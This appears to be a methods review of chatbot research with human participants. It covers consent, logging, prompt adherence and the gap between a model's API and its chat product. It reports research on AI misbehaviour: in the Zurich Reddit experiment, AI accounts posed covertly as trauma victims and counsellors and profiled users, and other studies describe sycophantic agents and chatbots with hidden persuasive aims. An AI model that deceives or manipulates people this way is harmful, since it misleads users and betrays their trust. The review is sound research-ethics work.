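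| The page records keystrokes or pasted text, often to detect AI-written answers | People may think that only what they send counts, and type something private before deleting it | Explain this before the first text box, and record timing without content where that is enough |
| The chatbot may give wrong or harmful replies | People may assume that a university has checked the replies | Warn them beforehand and correct known falsehoods afterwards |
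| Conversations mention other people | The participant can consent, but the friend in the story cannot | Ask participants to leave out names, and remove identifying details before sharing anything |

Velez and colleagues' service shows how many parties can be involved in a study. They kept conversations in a university account on Amazon's cloud, accessed the models through Amazon, and could read transcripts on a dashboard. They also requested a "handoff document" from participants who already used AI. This document, written by the participant's usual AI model, described the participant's preferences. It may contain things the participant has forgotten telling the model.

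*Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies* (Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, 2026) examines which of these arrangements people mind, using responses from 157 Americans on Prolific. Each participant read 12 short invitations to imaginary chatbot studies. The invitations were drawn from 864 possible combinations of seven features: the topic, who ran the model, how far researchers would anonymise the data, how long they would keep it, whether it would train the model, who else could use it, and whether researchers would ask again before reusing it. Participants said they would join 61.4% of the studies.

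Anonymity had by far the strongest effect. People were also less willing to give medical information than to discuss films, and less willing to let researchers keep data indefinitely than for two months. They were more willing when their data would help tailor the model's responses to them. Whether OpenAI or the US National Science Foundation ran the model made no detectable difference. The abstract lists wider data access as something that made people less willing, but in the detailed results it reduced trust and had no significant overall effect on willingness.

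Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, found something similar when they asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate scenarios in which someone shared their chat history. Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details made sharing more acceptable to them, but the recipient, whether a hospital or a technology company, had no detectable effect. Of these users, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, and 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT.

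Both studies used imaginary scenarios, and people may decide differently about their own data. Indifference to who runs the model may also reflect ignorance, since 84% of Alzughbi and colleagues' participants did not know how corporate and independent models differ. Anonymity is the safeguard that most increases participation, but it is among the hardest to guarantee in chat studies, because a detailed account of a quarrel can identify its writer without a name. Researchers may therefore be unable to keep a consent form's promise of full anonymity.

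In data donation, people export their own records from a service and give them to researchers. Groot Kormelink, Houwing and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful informed consent?*, asked twenty people to think aloud while donating records from platforms such as YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. The software displayed each person's data and let them search it and delete anything before donating. Most overlooked or misunderstood this option. Privacy influenced which platform they chose, but they thought about it less once they began donating. The sample is too small to estimate how common such oversights and misunderstandings are among the public, but it shows that people do not always use the control over data they are offered.

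Niek de Schipper, a research engineer at the University of Amsterdam and one of Groot Kormelink's co-authors, describes a similar procedure in a Utrecht University study of 15 students' ChatGPT conversations. Students reviewed their chats in a searchable table before pressing a button to share them. A research assistant sat with them, answered questions and helped with the download. The university also signed an assurance that it would never compel the researchers to hand over chats in fraud or plagiarism cases. An unsupervised version of the study would have no assistant, but the university could still give the assurance, which would protect even students who did not read the consent form.

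### Rules for low-risk research

In the United States, the main regulation is the Common Rule, which covers federally funded research with people and which many universities apply more widely. Its 2018 revision requires consent forms to open with a concise summary of the key information. It also exempts several kinds of low-risk study from most of its requirements, including many surveys and "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless tasks for adults who agree in advance. If researchers mislead participants about the purpose of such a task, the exemption applies only if participants agreed beforehand to being unaware or misled. Universities have exempted quite ambitious studies. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology exempted the conspiracy experiments, and Yale and Columbia exempted Velez and colleagues' study. The researchers obtained consent in all of these studies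 anyway.

An ethics board can also waive consent. Sen and colleagues give four conditions from an earlier version of the US regulation: the research involves no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and participants receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate. The 2018 revision added a fifth condition, under which researchers who use identifiable data must show that they could not practicably do the study without the identifiers.

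The European Union has no single equivalent of the American exemption. Ethics review varies between countries and universities. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, which chats usually contain. If researchers rely on consent as their legal basis, it must be specific, freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Information about health, ethnicity or political opinions needs further justification, such as explicit consent. Researchers must be able to prove that a person consented, but, as Ma and colleagues note, the GDPR does not require proof that the person understood the terms.

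### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the researchers told neither its members nor its moderators what they were doing.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply, according to their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). In the first, AI models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the post's author, which another model had guessed from that person's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The researchers wrote that one of them had checked every comment for harmful content, but the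 accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some personal, professional or social identity.

Replies that used the personal profile earned deltas 18% of the time, replies based on the post alone 17%, and the specially trained model's replies 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. Profiling people without their knowledge was one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, and it raised the success rate by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. The rates are uncertain because the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that had not been deleted. If posters who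 were not persuaded deleted their posts more often, the AI's reported success rate is too high.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university first replied that the project "yields important insights", that its risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The lead researcher received a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts and let the moderators release the comments.

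The researchers' summary stated that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. However, a university spokeswoman told the *Washington Post* that the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, and that this advice was not binding (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules, defended the study as important to society, and decided not to publish it. The committee said that it would review such projects more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on them.

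### Does asking for consent spoil the experiment?

The Zurich researchers argued that people who know about an attempt to persuade them behave differently, so a study with consent cannot show how people respond to a hidden campaign. The concern is reasonable, and Velez and colleagues list a similar limitation of their own study: participants knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive information.

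One reply is that researchers can withhold a detail without hiding the study. Ma and colleagues did not tell parents beforehand that the consent page was the focus of their experiment, and their ethics board approved this. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants consented, then learned in the debriefing whether a human or an AI had been trying to persuade them and what the correct answers to the factual questions were. Unlike the people on Reddit, these participants knew they were in a study and could leave. But they were still in an experiment set up for them, so partial disclosure answers only part of the Zurich argument.

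Researchers can study covert persuasion in everyday conversations if people consent in advance to an experiment without knowing its topic. Velez and colleagues told participants how long the study would last and what it paid, and warned them that they might encounter persuasion. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever there was an opening. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36.

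Asking for consent, however, meant that participants selected themselves. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The sample was more politically engaged than registered voters in general. A secret experiment avoids this kind of self-selection, though everyone in the Zurich study had chosen to post on a debating forum, which is another kind.

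Recruited participants can also do things with real consequences. In one experiment in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Researchers could therefore have studied how AI persuasion affects what people do, not just the opinions they report, without deceiving a forum.

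The Zurich team could also have asked the moderators, who had helped other researchers who approached them first. The moderators told the forum that they would have refused, which may be why the team didn't ask. OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. Researchers can't learn from an archive whether the original poster would have changed their mind, but they can use the real opinions in it as topics for consenting participants to argue about.

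Researchers can measure how much disclosure changes behaviour by randomly assigning participants to a consent page that either mentions persuasion in general or names the topic, then comparing how far each group's opinions move. A large difference would show how much naming the topic changes the result, and a small one would remove the reason for withholding the topic.

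## Building the chat task and logging what happens

After consenting, participants start the task. Researchers can observe people using their own accounts with a commercial product, as a later section describes, or build a chat page and connect it to a model through an API. Building the page lets researchers write the model's hidden instructions, decide which participants get which version and keep a complete record, but they also have to keep the page working whenever people take part.

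### How the page, the survey and the model connect

*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) describes a free tool with a typical design. The participant fills in an online survey, and one page of the survey embeds the chat, which is a separate web page. The chat page's URL contains a participant number, a condition label and the model's name. When the participant sends a message, the researchers' server saves it, forwards it to the model's provider and returns the reply. The server resends the system prompt and the whole conversation each time, because an API call usually has no access to earlier ones. The researchers later use the participant number to link the conversation to the survey answers.

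Anyone who copies the chat's address can open it outside the study, which adds junk to the data and increases the cost. Simple Chat lets researchers admit only known participant numbers and cap the length of conversations. These limits are off by default because suitable values depend on the study. A cap can also alter the experiment, since it cuts off the participants with the most to say.

### From the task to the completion code

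Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested whether personalised financial advice changes people's decisions. They asked 240 American investors, recruited through Prolific, to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers used data from real companies, removed the names, and gave an argument for and an argument against each one. Participants ranked the companies before the chat, which provided a baseline for measuring change. All six possible orders appeared, so no answer was obvious.

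The **system prompt** had four blocks. One gave the model a ranking to argue for, and another set out a six-stage argument and limited the model to facts that participants could also see. A style block told the model either to use plain sentences or to match its manner to the participant's personality. A context block either left out personal details or gave the participant's age, job, income and values and told the model to tie its advice to them. Separate blocks let researchers change one part of a prompt and keep the rest word for word the same.

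The software assigned each participant to one of the four combinations of style and context after the first ranking. It chose the model's ranking when the participant reached the chat, rotating through the six orders regardless of the participant's opinion. A server should save each assignment immediately and look it up if the page reloads, because a refresh could otherwise give someone a second condition.

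In the conversation, a button for moving on appeared after the participant's fifth message, and the chat closed after ten minutes. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) required at least ten minutes of discussion as well as five messages. A longer minimum exposes participants to more of the treatment, but it also gives them more reason to leave or pad their messages.

For the **outcome questions**, participants ranked the companies again, rated the AI, and said whether its style and advice had felt tailored to them. Of those whose advice drew on their circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The two groups' ratings of the AI's quality, intelligence and trustworthiness did not detectably differ, so a study that only asked people to rate the AI would have missed the effect.

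Finally, participants read a debriefing and received a **completion code**, which shows Prolific that they have finished and should be paid. The page should issue this code itself. In a trial of a career chatbot, described below, the model had to post the code as part of a scripted ending, which appeared in 97% to 98% of sessions. Some of the remaining sessions may have been unfinished, but participants should not lose payment because a model omitted the code.

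### A logging plan

Nobody watches the sessions, so the log has to answer questions that researchers may think of only months later.

| Field | What to save | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The assigned condition and the time of assignment | Whom should the analysis compare, including people who left? |
| Model version | The exact name that the API returns with each reply | Did the model change partway through? |
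| Settings | Temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words), reasoning effort and length limit | Could another team repeat the study? |
| System prompt | The full text sent for this participant | Did this person's chatbot have the right instructions? |
| Messages | Every message from both sides with its time, including edited and regenerated ones | What treatment did this person receive? |
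| Delays | Time until the first words appear and until the reply ends | Was one condition slower than another? |
| Errors | Failed calls, retries and replies cut short | Did a fault produce this result? |
| Device | Phone or computer, browser and window size | Did some people see a different layout or type less? |
| Window switches | When the participant left the page and came back | Could a long pause have been an absence? |
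| Exit point | The last page and last action | Where did people leave, and from which condition? |

The system prompt belongs in the log even when researchers think they know what it was. Simple Chat can give each participant a personal prompt through a code in the chat's URL. If that code is missing or invalid, the chat uses the project's default prompt. The conversation still looks normal, so researchers can detect the error only from the saved prompt.

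Response delays can change how people rate an AI's replies. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, made GPT-4o's replies start after 2, 9 or 20 seconds and analysed data from 240 people. The delay did not detectably change how many prompts people wrote. But on a seven-point scale, people rated the 2-second replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness, against 6.09 and 6.11 for the slower ones. In a study comparing a fast model with one that reasons for longer, a difference in ratings could therefore come from the wait rather than the quality of the replies.

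Delays of this size also arise by accident. When Bermudez Schettino and colleagues tested their tool, replies typically began within about two seconds if the text appeared as the model produced it. In the worst combination of model, device and load, one reply in twenty took more than 20 seconds to begin.

Tan and colleagues used their logs to remove 63 participants whose typical wait exceeded the assigned one by more than 20%. That rule allows an extra 0.4 seconds in the fastest condition and 4 seconds in the slowest, so a poor connection is more likely to disqualify someone in the fastest. Removing people after assignment can unbalance the groups, as dropout can. The final groups were almost equal in size (79, 80 and 81), which is reassuring, but the kinds of people in them could still differ. Analysing everyone as assigned, alongside the filtered sample, would show how much the rule affected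 the results.

Window switches are limited evidence of what participants are doing. A browser can record that someone left the page, but not whether they consulted another chatbot or answered the door. Someone with a second screen can also look elsewhere without leaving the page.

### Why people in one condition receive different treatments

Giving everyone in a condition the same system prompt does not give them the same conversation.

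A language model writes one piece of text at a time, usually drawing each piece at random from a set of weighted possibilities. Because of this process, called sampling, two people who type the same sentence can get different replies. Suppose that at ten points in a reply the model chooses between two words with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and that the choices are independent. The chance that two participants get the same word at one point is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and the chance that they match at all ten is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but commercial services generally don't guarantee identical replies even then. Some variation is useful, because a result based on many different replies depends less on the wording of any one reply.

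Providers can also update a model during a study. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) cites a review of 153 human-computer interaction papers that found the field relies on closed models whose behaviour can shift during a deployment. Running all conditions at the same time keeps the comparison fair because an update affects all of them, although the results then average over two models. If researchers run one condition in March and another in April, they cannot separate the effect of an update from that of the treatment.

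Users also shape the conversation, which goes differently when someone replies in three words than when they write a page. The treatment can change how much people write. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the average message count fell from 12.7 to 11.5 when the AI matched the participant's style. Long conversations can also pull a model away from its assigned role. In the simulated conversations of *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), a score for keeping to the role fell by a median of 21.0 points without intervention and by 6.9 points when the model received corrective instructions during the conversation.

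### A career chatbot and its instructions

Nepal and colleagues had participants reflect on their careers over four days, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly the same questions in a survey form. They ran the trial first with students and then with a larger sample from Prolific. In the Prolific study, people who had talked to the agent finished slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than those who had used the form.

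To find out why, the researchers examined all 17,930 turns of conversation from 185 people. They coded each of the agent's turns for nine kinds of move, such as asking an open question, praising, giving advice, challenging the participant or asking for a decision. They then compared the results with the system prompt.

In the Prolific study, 72% of the agent's replies kept to the prompt's limit of one or two sentences. Compliance fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. The prompt also told the agent not to be overly agreeable, but it praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its turns. It was told to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged people in 1.2% of turns, about the same as the 1.1% with the students, whose prompt had not asked for any challenge.

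Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that someone could check from the text, and ignored rules about manner. The evidence is strongest for challenge. Praise fell from 84% of turns in the student study to 52% in the Prolific study. The Prolific study's firmer instruction may have helped, but its participants were also different. The agent also broke some checkable rules. In the student study, it was supposed to ask one question at a time, but 39% of its turns contained several.

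The agent's behavior varied widely between participants. It praised one person in 24% of its turns and another in 73%, and over the four sessions it challenged only 45% of participants at least once. If being challenged raised some outcome by one point, the group's average would rise by just 0.45 points, and researchers who didn't read the transcripts might conclude that challenging people hardly works.

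Random assignment does not make participants who received more of a behaviour comparable to those who received less. In this trial, participants who got more praise also reported more doubt. The link disappeared once the researchers accounted for initial doubt, because people who were already doubtful drew more praise from the agent.

Of 32 associations tested across the participants' overall conversations, one survived. People whom the agent asked more often to make a decision ended the study with more doubt (standardised coefficient 0.25, confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36). When participants declined to choose, the agent almost always asked again, and the commitments it then obtained were the weakest recorded. This may explain part of the trial's result. But indecisive people would both receive more requests and feel more doubt later, and the researchers call the association a candidate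 explanation, not a proven cause. An experiment could test whether repeated requests cause doubt by randomly limiting how often the agent may ask.

### Fixing what can be fixed and measuring the rest

Researchers can keep the model version constant by requesting a dated release, such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13". Providers eventually withdraw old releases, though, so others may not be able to repeat the study later. Running a downloadable model on the university's own computers avoids this problem, but participants then talk to a model that few of them use in daily life.

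Software can enforce some instructions. For example, a server can count the sentences or the requests for a decision in a reply before showing it. Neither prompt got the model to challenge the user, so Nepal and colleagues suggest having a second model do nothing but write one counterargument per session, and logging whether it arrived.

Researchers have to check the remaining rules in the transcripts. Nepal and colleagues had two people independently code the same 200 turns, then tested four AI models on the turns where the people agreed. They used a model for a code only if its agreement with the human answers, corrected for chance, came within 0.05 of the two people's agreement with each other. One model qualified for ten of the twelve codes. They used a stronger model for the other two, one of which was "challenge".

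If researchers don't test an AI coder before using it to label sessions, they may underreport problems. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study of a voice assistant for older adults, human reviewers checked a sample of sessions and marked 30 turns in which the assistant had drifted from its task. The AI coder marked only 15 of them.

Some qualities are hard even for people to rate. Trained raters in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) agreed only moderately about how manipulative a conversation was. The conditions still differed clearly, with chatbots that had a hidden aim averaging 4.54 for pursuing it and control chatbots averaging 1.42. Ratings like these can confirm that two conditions differed as planned, even if they measure any single conversation poorly.

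Rahman and colleagues had an AI judge read all 240 transcripts without knowing the conditions, then repeated the check with a second judge. The chatbot argued for its assigned ranking in every session. It followed its script far more closely than the career agent did, perhaps because GPT-5.4 is a newer model or because the script consisted of concrete steps and facts. The judges also found stronger signs that the chatbot used personal circumstances than that it matched style, which fits the idea that manner is harder to control by instruction.

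Another check is to repeat the task with several models. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compared models from three providers and a baseline, with 50 people in each group, to test whether talking to a model changes people's values. It also compared the length of the models' replies and how much participants wrote, and found that people engaged with the three models similarly. Groups of 50 can reliably detect only fairly large differences between models, of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Similar results from the three models are therefore better evidence that an effect is general than that the models are equivalent.

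### Personalised advice over five days

Small differences between prompts can matter as much as the feature under study. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received a summary of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a long survey about the participant, and the third's had no information about them.

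People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by about 0.15 points on the study's scale, and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation had no detectable effect on these changes, which the researchers attribute mainly to repeated exposure. Since every group talked to a chatbot, the study cannot separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day.

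In the transcripts, counts of personal disclosures rose faster in the group whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions, although on the questionnaires these participants did not report more intimate conversations than the others. The researchers treated the counts as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

In the first session, the memory group was already 0.35 standard deviations less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. Memory could not have caused the gap, because there were no earlier conversations to remember. The researchers suggest the cause was the prompt, which told the memory group's chatbot how to personalise its replies. A fairer control might give the chatbot the same instructions and an equally long summary containing nothing personal.

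Before the main study, the researchers ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and read the conversations to check that the personalisation worked. The model sometimes escalated the emotional tone, making a participant's problem sound worse than they had described it, so the researchers changed the instructions and tested them again internally. The paper reports this change for all the conditions, but the prompts in its appendix include the rule against escalation only for the personalised chatbots. If the study used those prompts, the groups differed in this rule as well as in memory.

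### Technical failures and pilots

Participants in remote studies had trouble with faulty software and confusing instructions long before chatbots. Schirra, Volkov and Narasimha (2023), in *Prototypes, platforms and protocols*, interviewed 22 experienced participants in unsupervised design research. Most of their problems came from the research platforms, the researchers' instructions and the prototypes they were testing. Some filed support tickets, and others quit. Researchers who see only completed sessions never learn about the people who quit.

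Chat studies add connections that can fail. In Tan and colleagues' study, 343 people finished the survey, but 34 had no usable chat log because the survey had failed to pass their session number to the chat page. The fault occurred before any model call and was unrelated to the condition, so it reduced the sample without biasing the comparison. A chat page that does not start without a valid participant number would catch this fault immediately, and a visible "report a problem" button would let participants explain what happened.

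Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, replaced some of the help an experimenter would give. Participants answered two questions about the task before starting, and those who got one wrong saw the instructions again and had a second try. They could reopen the instructions during the chat. A typing indicator showed when a reply was coming, so that participants would not mistake a pause for a crash.

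Piloting means running the study on a small scale first to find faults before they spoil the main sample. Researchers can begin by acting as awkward participants themselves, sending empty messages, refreshing the page, using an old phone and going off topic. They can then use automated browsers to open many chats at once and test whether the server can handle the load. The last step is a paid pilot with people from the same marketplace, because strangers misread instructions in ways researchers cannot predict. Researchers should exclude pilot participants from the main study, as Tan and colleagues did.

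The size of a pilot limits which faults it can reveal. If a fault affects a share *p* of participants, the chance of seeing it at least once among *n* people is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that affects one person in ten has a 96% chance of appearing in a pilot of 30 people. A fault that affects one in a hundred has a 70% chance of appearing among 119 people, and researchers would need about 300 people for a 95% chance.

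Tan and colleagues ran three pilots with a total of 80 people and reported that the procedure went smoothly, but logs were later missing for about one in ten participants. A fault that common would almost certainly have affected some of those 80 people, so either it began after the pilots or nobody compared the pilots' logs with their survey records. Researchers can guard against both by opening the main study to the first 20 or 30 participants, pausing recruitment, and checking that every finished survey has a complete conversation under the correct prompt.

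## Observing deployed AI products through their users

A chat page built for a study differs from the products participants use at home. Many people already have ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini accounts, often with months of conversations in them. Researchers can ask them to enter questions in those accounts (field evaluation) or to share copies of past conversations (data donation). Companies also run experiments on their own users, but outsiders learn about these only when a company decides to describe one.

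### Why the API and the product give different answers

ChatGPT adds the company's system prompt to a user's question. It may also add facts saved from earlier conversations (its memory) and the user's custom instructions, which people write in their settings to describe themselves and the replies they want. It may search the web before answering. The account type can determine which model answers and how long it reasons, and the company may be testing a new feature on the account. By contrast, an API request normally contains only what the researchers put in it.

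Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how much a system's API and chat website still differ when nobody has personalised the account. They sent identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through both the API and the website, five times each. The questions came from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy. The researchers opened new accounts, switched off memory and web search, and started each question in a fresh browser. Gemini's search could not be switched off, so they told the model not to use it. They submitted the API and website versions of each question within seconds of each other, so a model update was unlikely to come between them.

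All seven systems were less accurate on the website than through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points and by 3.4 on average. Website answers were also slightly less repeatable. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time on the website, against 96.9% through the API. The systems' ranking by API score only loosely predicted their website ranking (an average correlation of 0.52), and the prediction was worst on benchmarks where scores were so close that a small shift changed the order.

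The sycophancy test showed the largest gap between the API and the website. It pairs a Reddit post about a quarrel with a rewritten version that reverses the blame, and a system loses points when it sides with the writer both times. The average score was 79.1% through the API and 67.2% on the website. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.6% to 44.2%, while GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly better on the website. The other six of the seven systems scored lower there, so an API study would have understated how readily their public versions agree with people.

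Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to close the accuracy gap between the API and the website by adding publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests. This made the API about as inconsistent as the website, but the average absolute gap across the five systems whose prompts were available only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Varying the temperature and the amount of reasoning did not explain the gap either. The remaining difference may come from a different version of the model, the way the company routes requests, or filters on the replies, and outsiders cannot find out which.

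The differences between ChatGPT and the API go beyond accuracy, and they are not stable. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each through ChatGPT and the API. With GPT-5.3, replies averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API, and 98% of ChatGPT's replies ended by asking for more information or offering further help, compared with 71% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, such endings became less common in ChatGPT (67%) than through the API (99%). The GPT-5.4 tests also used web search and longer reasoning, so the version may not be the only cause. The medical content differed much less. Both routes recommended similar levels of care, and the conditions, tests and treatments they mentioned overlapped almost as much between routes as between repeated runs of the same route.

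Some features exist only in the product, such as ChatGPT Health, a mode for personal health questions. Pu and colleagues also tested this mode. They selected it for all 50 questions, but it switched on for only 42. The other eight were about somebody else's health.

The gap between a model's behavior through the API and on the website can also change over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chat websites, notes that companies make many updates without announcing them. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how readily chatbots validate pseudo-science, Grok 4.1 Fast had similar average scores through the API (74.8) and on the website (71.7) in November 2025. Three months later, the API average was 75.0, but the website average had fallen to 5.5 because thirteen of the fifteen website runs scored zero. A researcher who tested only the API would have missed this drop.

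### The same questions in 800 people's accounts

These audits used new or unpersonalised accounts, which few regular users have. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, sent their questions through accounts that belonged to participants. (Two of the three also worked on the 2026 benchmark audit, but its lead author is a different Wang.)

The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, in equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and paid them $12 an hour. Each participant logged in, opened a link to GPT-4o mini (ChatGPT users) or Gemini 2.0 Flash (Gemini users), pasted in a question, and copied the reply back into the survey. They did this for 13 questions in random order, with a new chat for each. Nine questions each asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants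 or university majors. Two came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a set of short moral judgments. The researchers limited the survey to 13 questions because more people quit longer versions during piloting.

The researchers then sent the same questions to the same two models through the API, without a user account. When asked to name some companies the person might like, the models named Tesla in 93% of API runs and 35% of users' sessions. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. Answers from users' accounts varied more than API answers on all nine recommendation questions. On one MMLU question, users' accounts gave all four answer options, including some that never appeared through the API. But the researchers chose the four test questions because their answers already varied through the API, so the results on these questions don't show how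 much personalisation lowers test scores in general.

Paying 800 people to copy and paste is slow, so the researchers also tried three ways of simulating a user through the API:

- **History** put a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, in front of the question.
- **Retrieval** did the same with WildChat conversations on subjects close to the question.
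- **Profile** gave the model a short invented description of the user, such as a village mayor who wants better public health services, with a few personal details.

Profile generally produced the most varied recommendations, more varied than those from real accounts. History and Retrieval produced less variety than real accounts did. Matching the variety of real accounts would not make a simulation accurate, since invented users could receive equally varied recommendations that differ from the ones real users get.

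The researchers also ran 514 MMLU questions, using ten simulated users instead of real accounts because of the cost. With Gemini, every simulated user scored below every plain API run. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one History user an answer that it never gave in ten plain runs.

### What the survey did to the accounts

The survey in the paper's appendix had participants check their account settings as well as copy and paste. Before the 13 questions, it told ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on, asked how many memories the account held, and offered a $0.40 bonus for pasting them in. It then sent them to the custom-instructions page and invited those who had left it blank to fill it in if they wanted to use it in daily life. Finally, it had them ask ChatGPT "What is my name?" and report whether it could answer.

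Some accounts may therefore have been more personalised during the study than before it. The survey did not ask whether memory had already been on or whether people had just written their custom instructions, so nobody can separate these participants from the rest. The link also sent everyone to one model, which some of them might not normally have used. Wang, Ho and Koyejo acknowledge that field evaluation still falls short of authentic use. Their main finding holds up, because memory and custom instructions are product features that the plain API lacks. But the 35% figure comes from accounts with memory switched on and a model that the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often ordinary users would see Tesla.

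Dropout also shaped the sample. Of the 1,606 people who began the survey, 800 completed it. In follow-up feedback, some who left said they did not want to create or log in to a chatbot account, and others blamed slow chatbots. Those who left probably included privacy-minded people, who may keep memory off.

### Separating the sources of variation

The gap between 93% and 35% could have five sources. Researchers need a different check for each.

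| Source | How it changes the reply | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Accounts differ in memory, instructions, location and subscription | Compare replies between users with repeated replies to one user |
| Repeated runs | The model samples its words at random | Have each user ask the same question at least twice, in new chats |
| Dates | The company updates the model or its prompt | Run every condition on the same days, and put a few fixed questions to a clean account daily |
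| Interface | The product adds prompts, tools and filters | Send the question through the API and a clean account at the same time |
| Copying errors | People paste the wrong reply or use an old chat | Compare pasted text with the original conversation |

Wang, Ho and Koyejo collected one reply per user to each question, so their data cannot separate differences between users from variation between repeated runs. If Tesla appears in 35% of replies, every user might have the same 35% chance of seeing it, with no effect from personalisation, or 35% of users might always see it and the rest never. The data would be the same in both cases.

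A second reply distinguishes them. If everyone has the same 35% chance, a user's two replies will disagree about Tesla 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 45.5% of the time. If the answer depends entirely on the user, they will never disagree. In between, researchers can calculate

share of variation due to users = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the proportion of replies that name Tesla and d is the proportion of users whose two replies disagree. If 20% of users got one reply with Tesla and one without, users would account for 1 − 0.20/0.455, or about 56% of the variation.

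The API runs can't supply the missing figure because they show only how much a plain model varies from run to run. The benchmark audit found that websites are less repeatable than the API, so using the API's figure would exaggerate the role of users.

The health audit shows how much repeating each question can change a conclusion. With web search on, the pages that GPT-5.4 cited through ChatGPT and through the API overlapped by an average of only 10.9% (pages cited in both replies divided by pages cited in either). But two runs through the same route overlapped by only 17% to 18%, so most of the apparent difference between routes was run-to-run variation, and the interface added a smaller, statistically clear difference. If Pu and colleagues had asked each question only once, the two routes would have appeared to use almost entirely different sources.

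Copying errors can look like either kind of variation. For three of the 13 questions, Wang, Ho and Koyejo asked participants for a share link, a web address that displays the original conversation, and checked a random 50 of these. Fifteen did not work and three led to the wrong question. Of the remaining 32, 27 were correct, four contained earlier conversation although participants should have started a new chat, and one had the wrong content. The true rate of correct links among usable ones could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 93%. This check also provides little information about participants whose links did not work, who may have made more mistakes elsewhere.

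### An improved design

A better version of the study could keep the same number of participants and nearly the same workload. Researchers would write 12 questions and have each participant ask six of them twice, so each person would paste 12 prompts instead of 13. With 400 users of one product, 200 people would ask each question.

In the survey, the researchers would first record each account's settings without changing them. Participants would ask all six questions before repeating any, because in a product with memory the first answer to a question could influence the second. Comparing first and second replies across all participants would show whether this happened. On the same days, the researchers would send the questions through the API and through their own new accounts. Comparing the API replies with those from the new accounts would show the effect of the interface, and comparing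 the new accounts' replies with those participants received would show the effect of people's history and settings.

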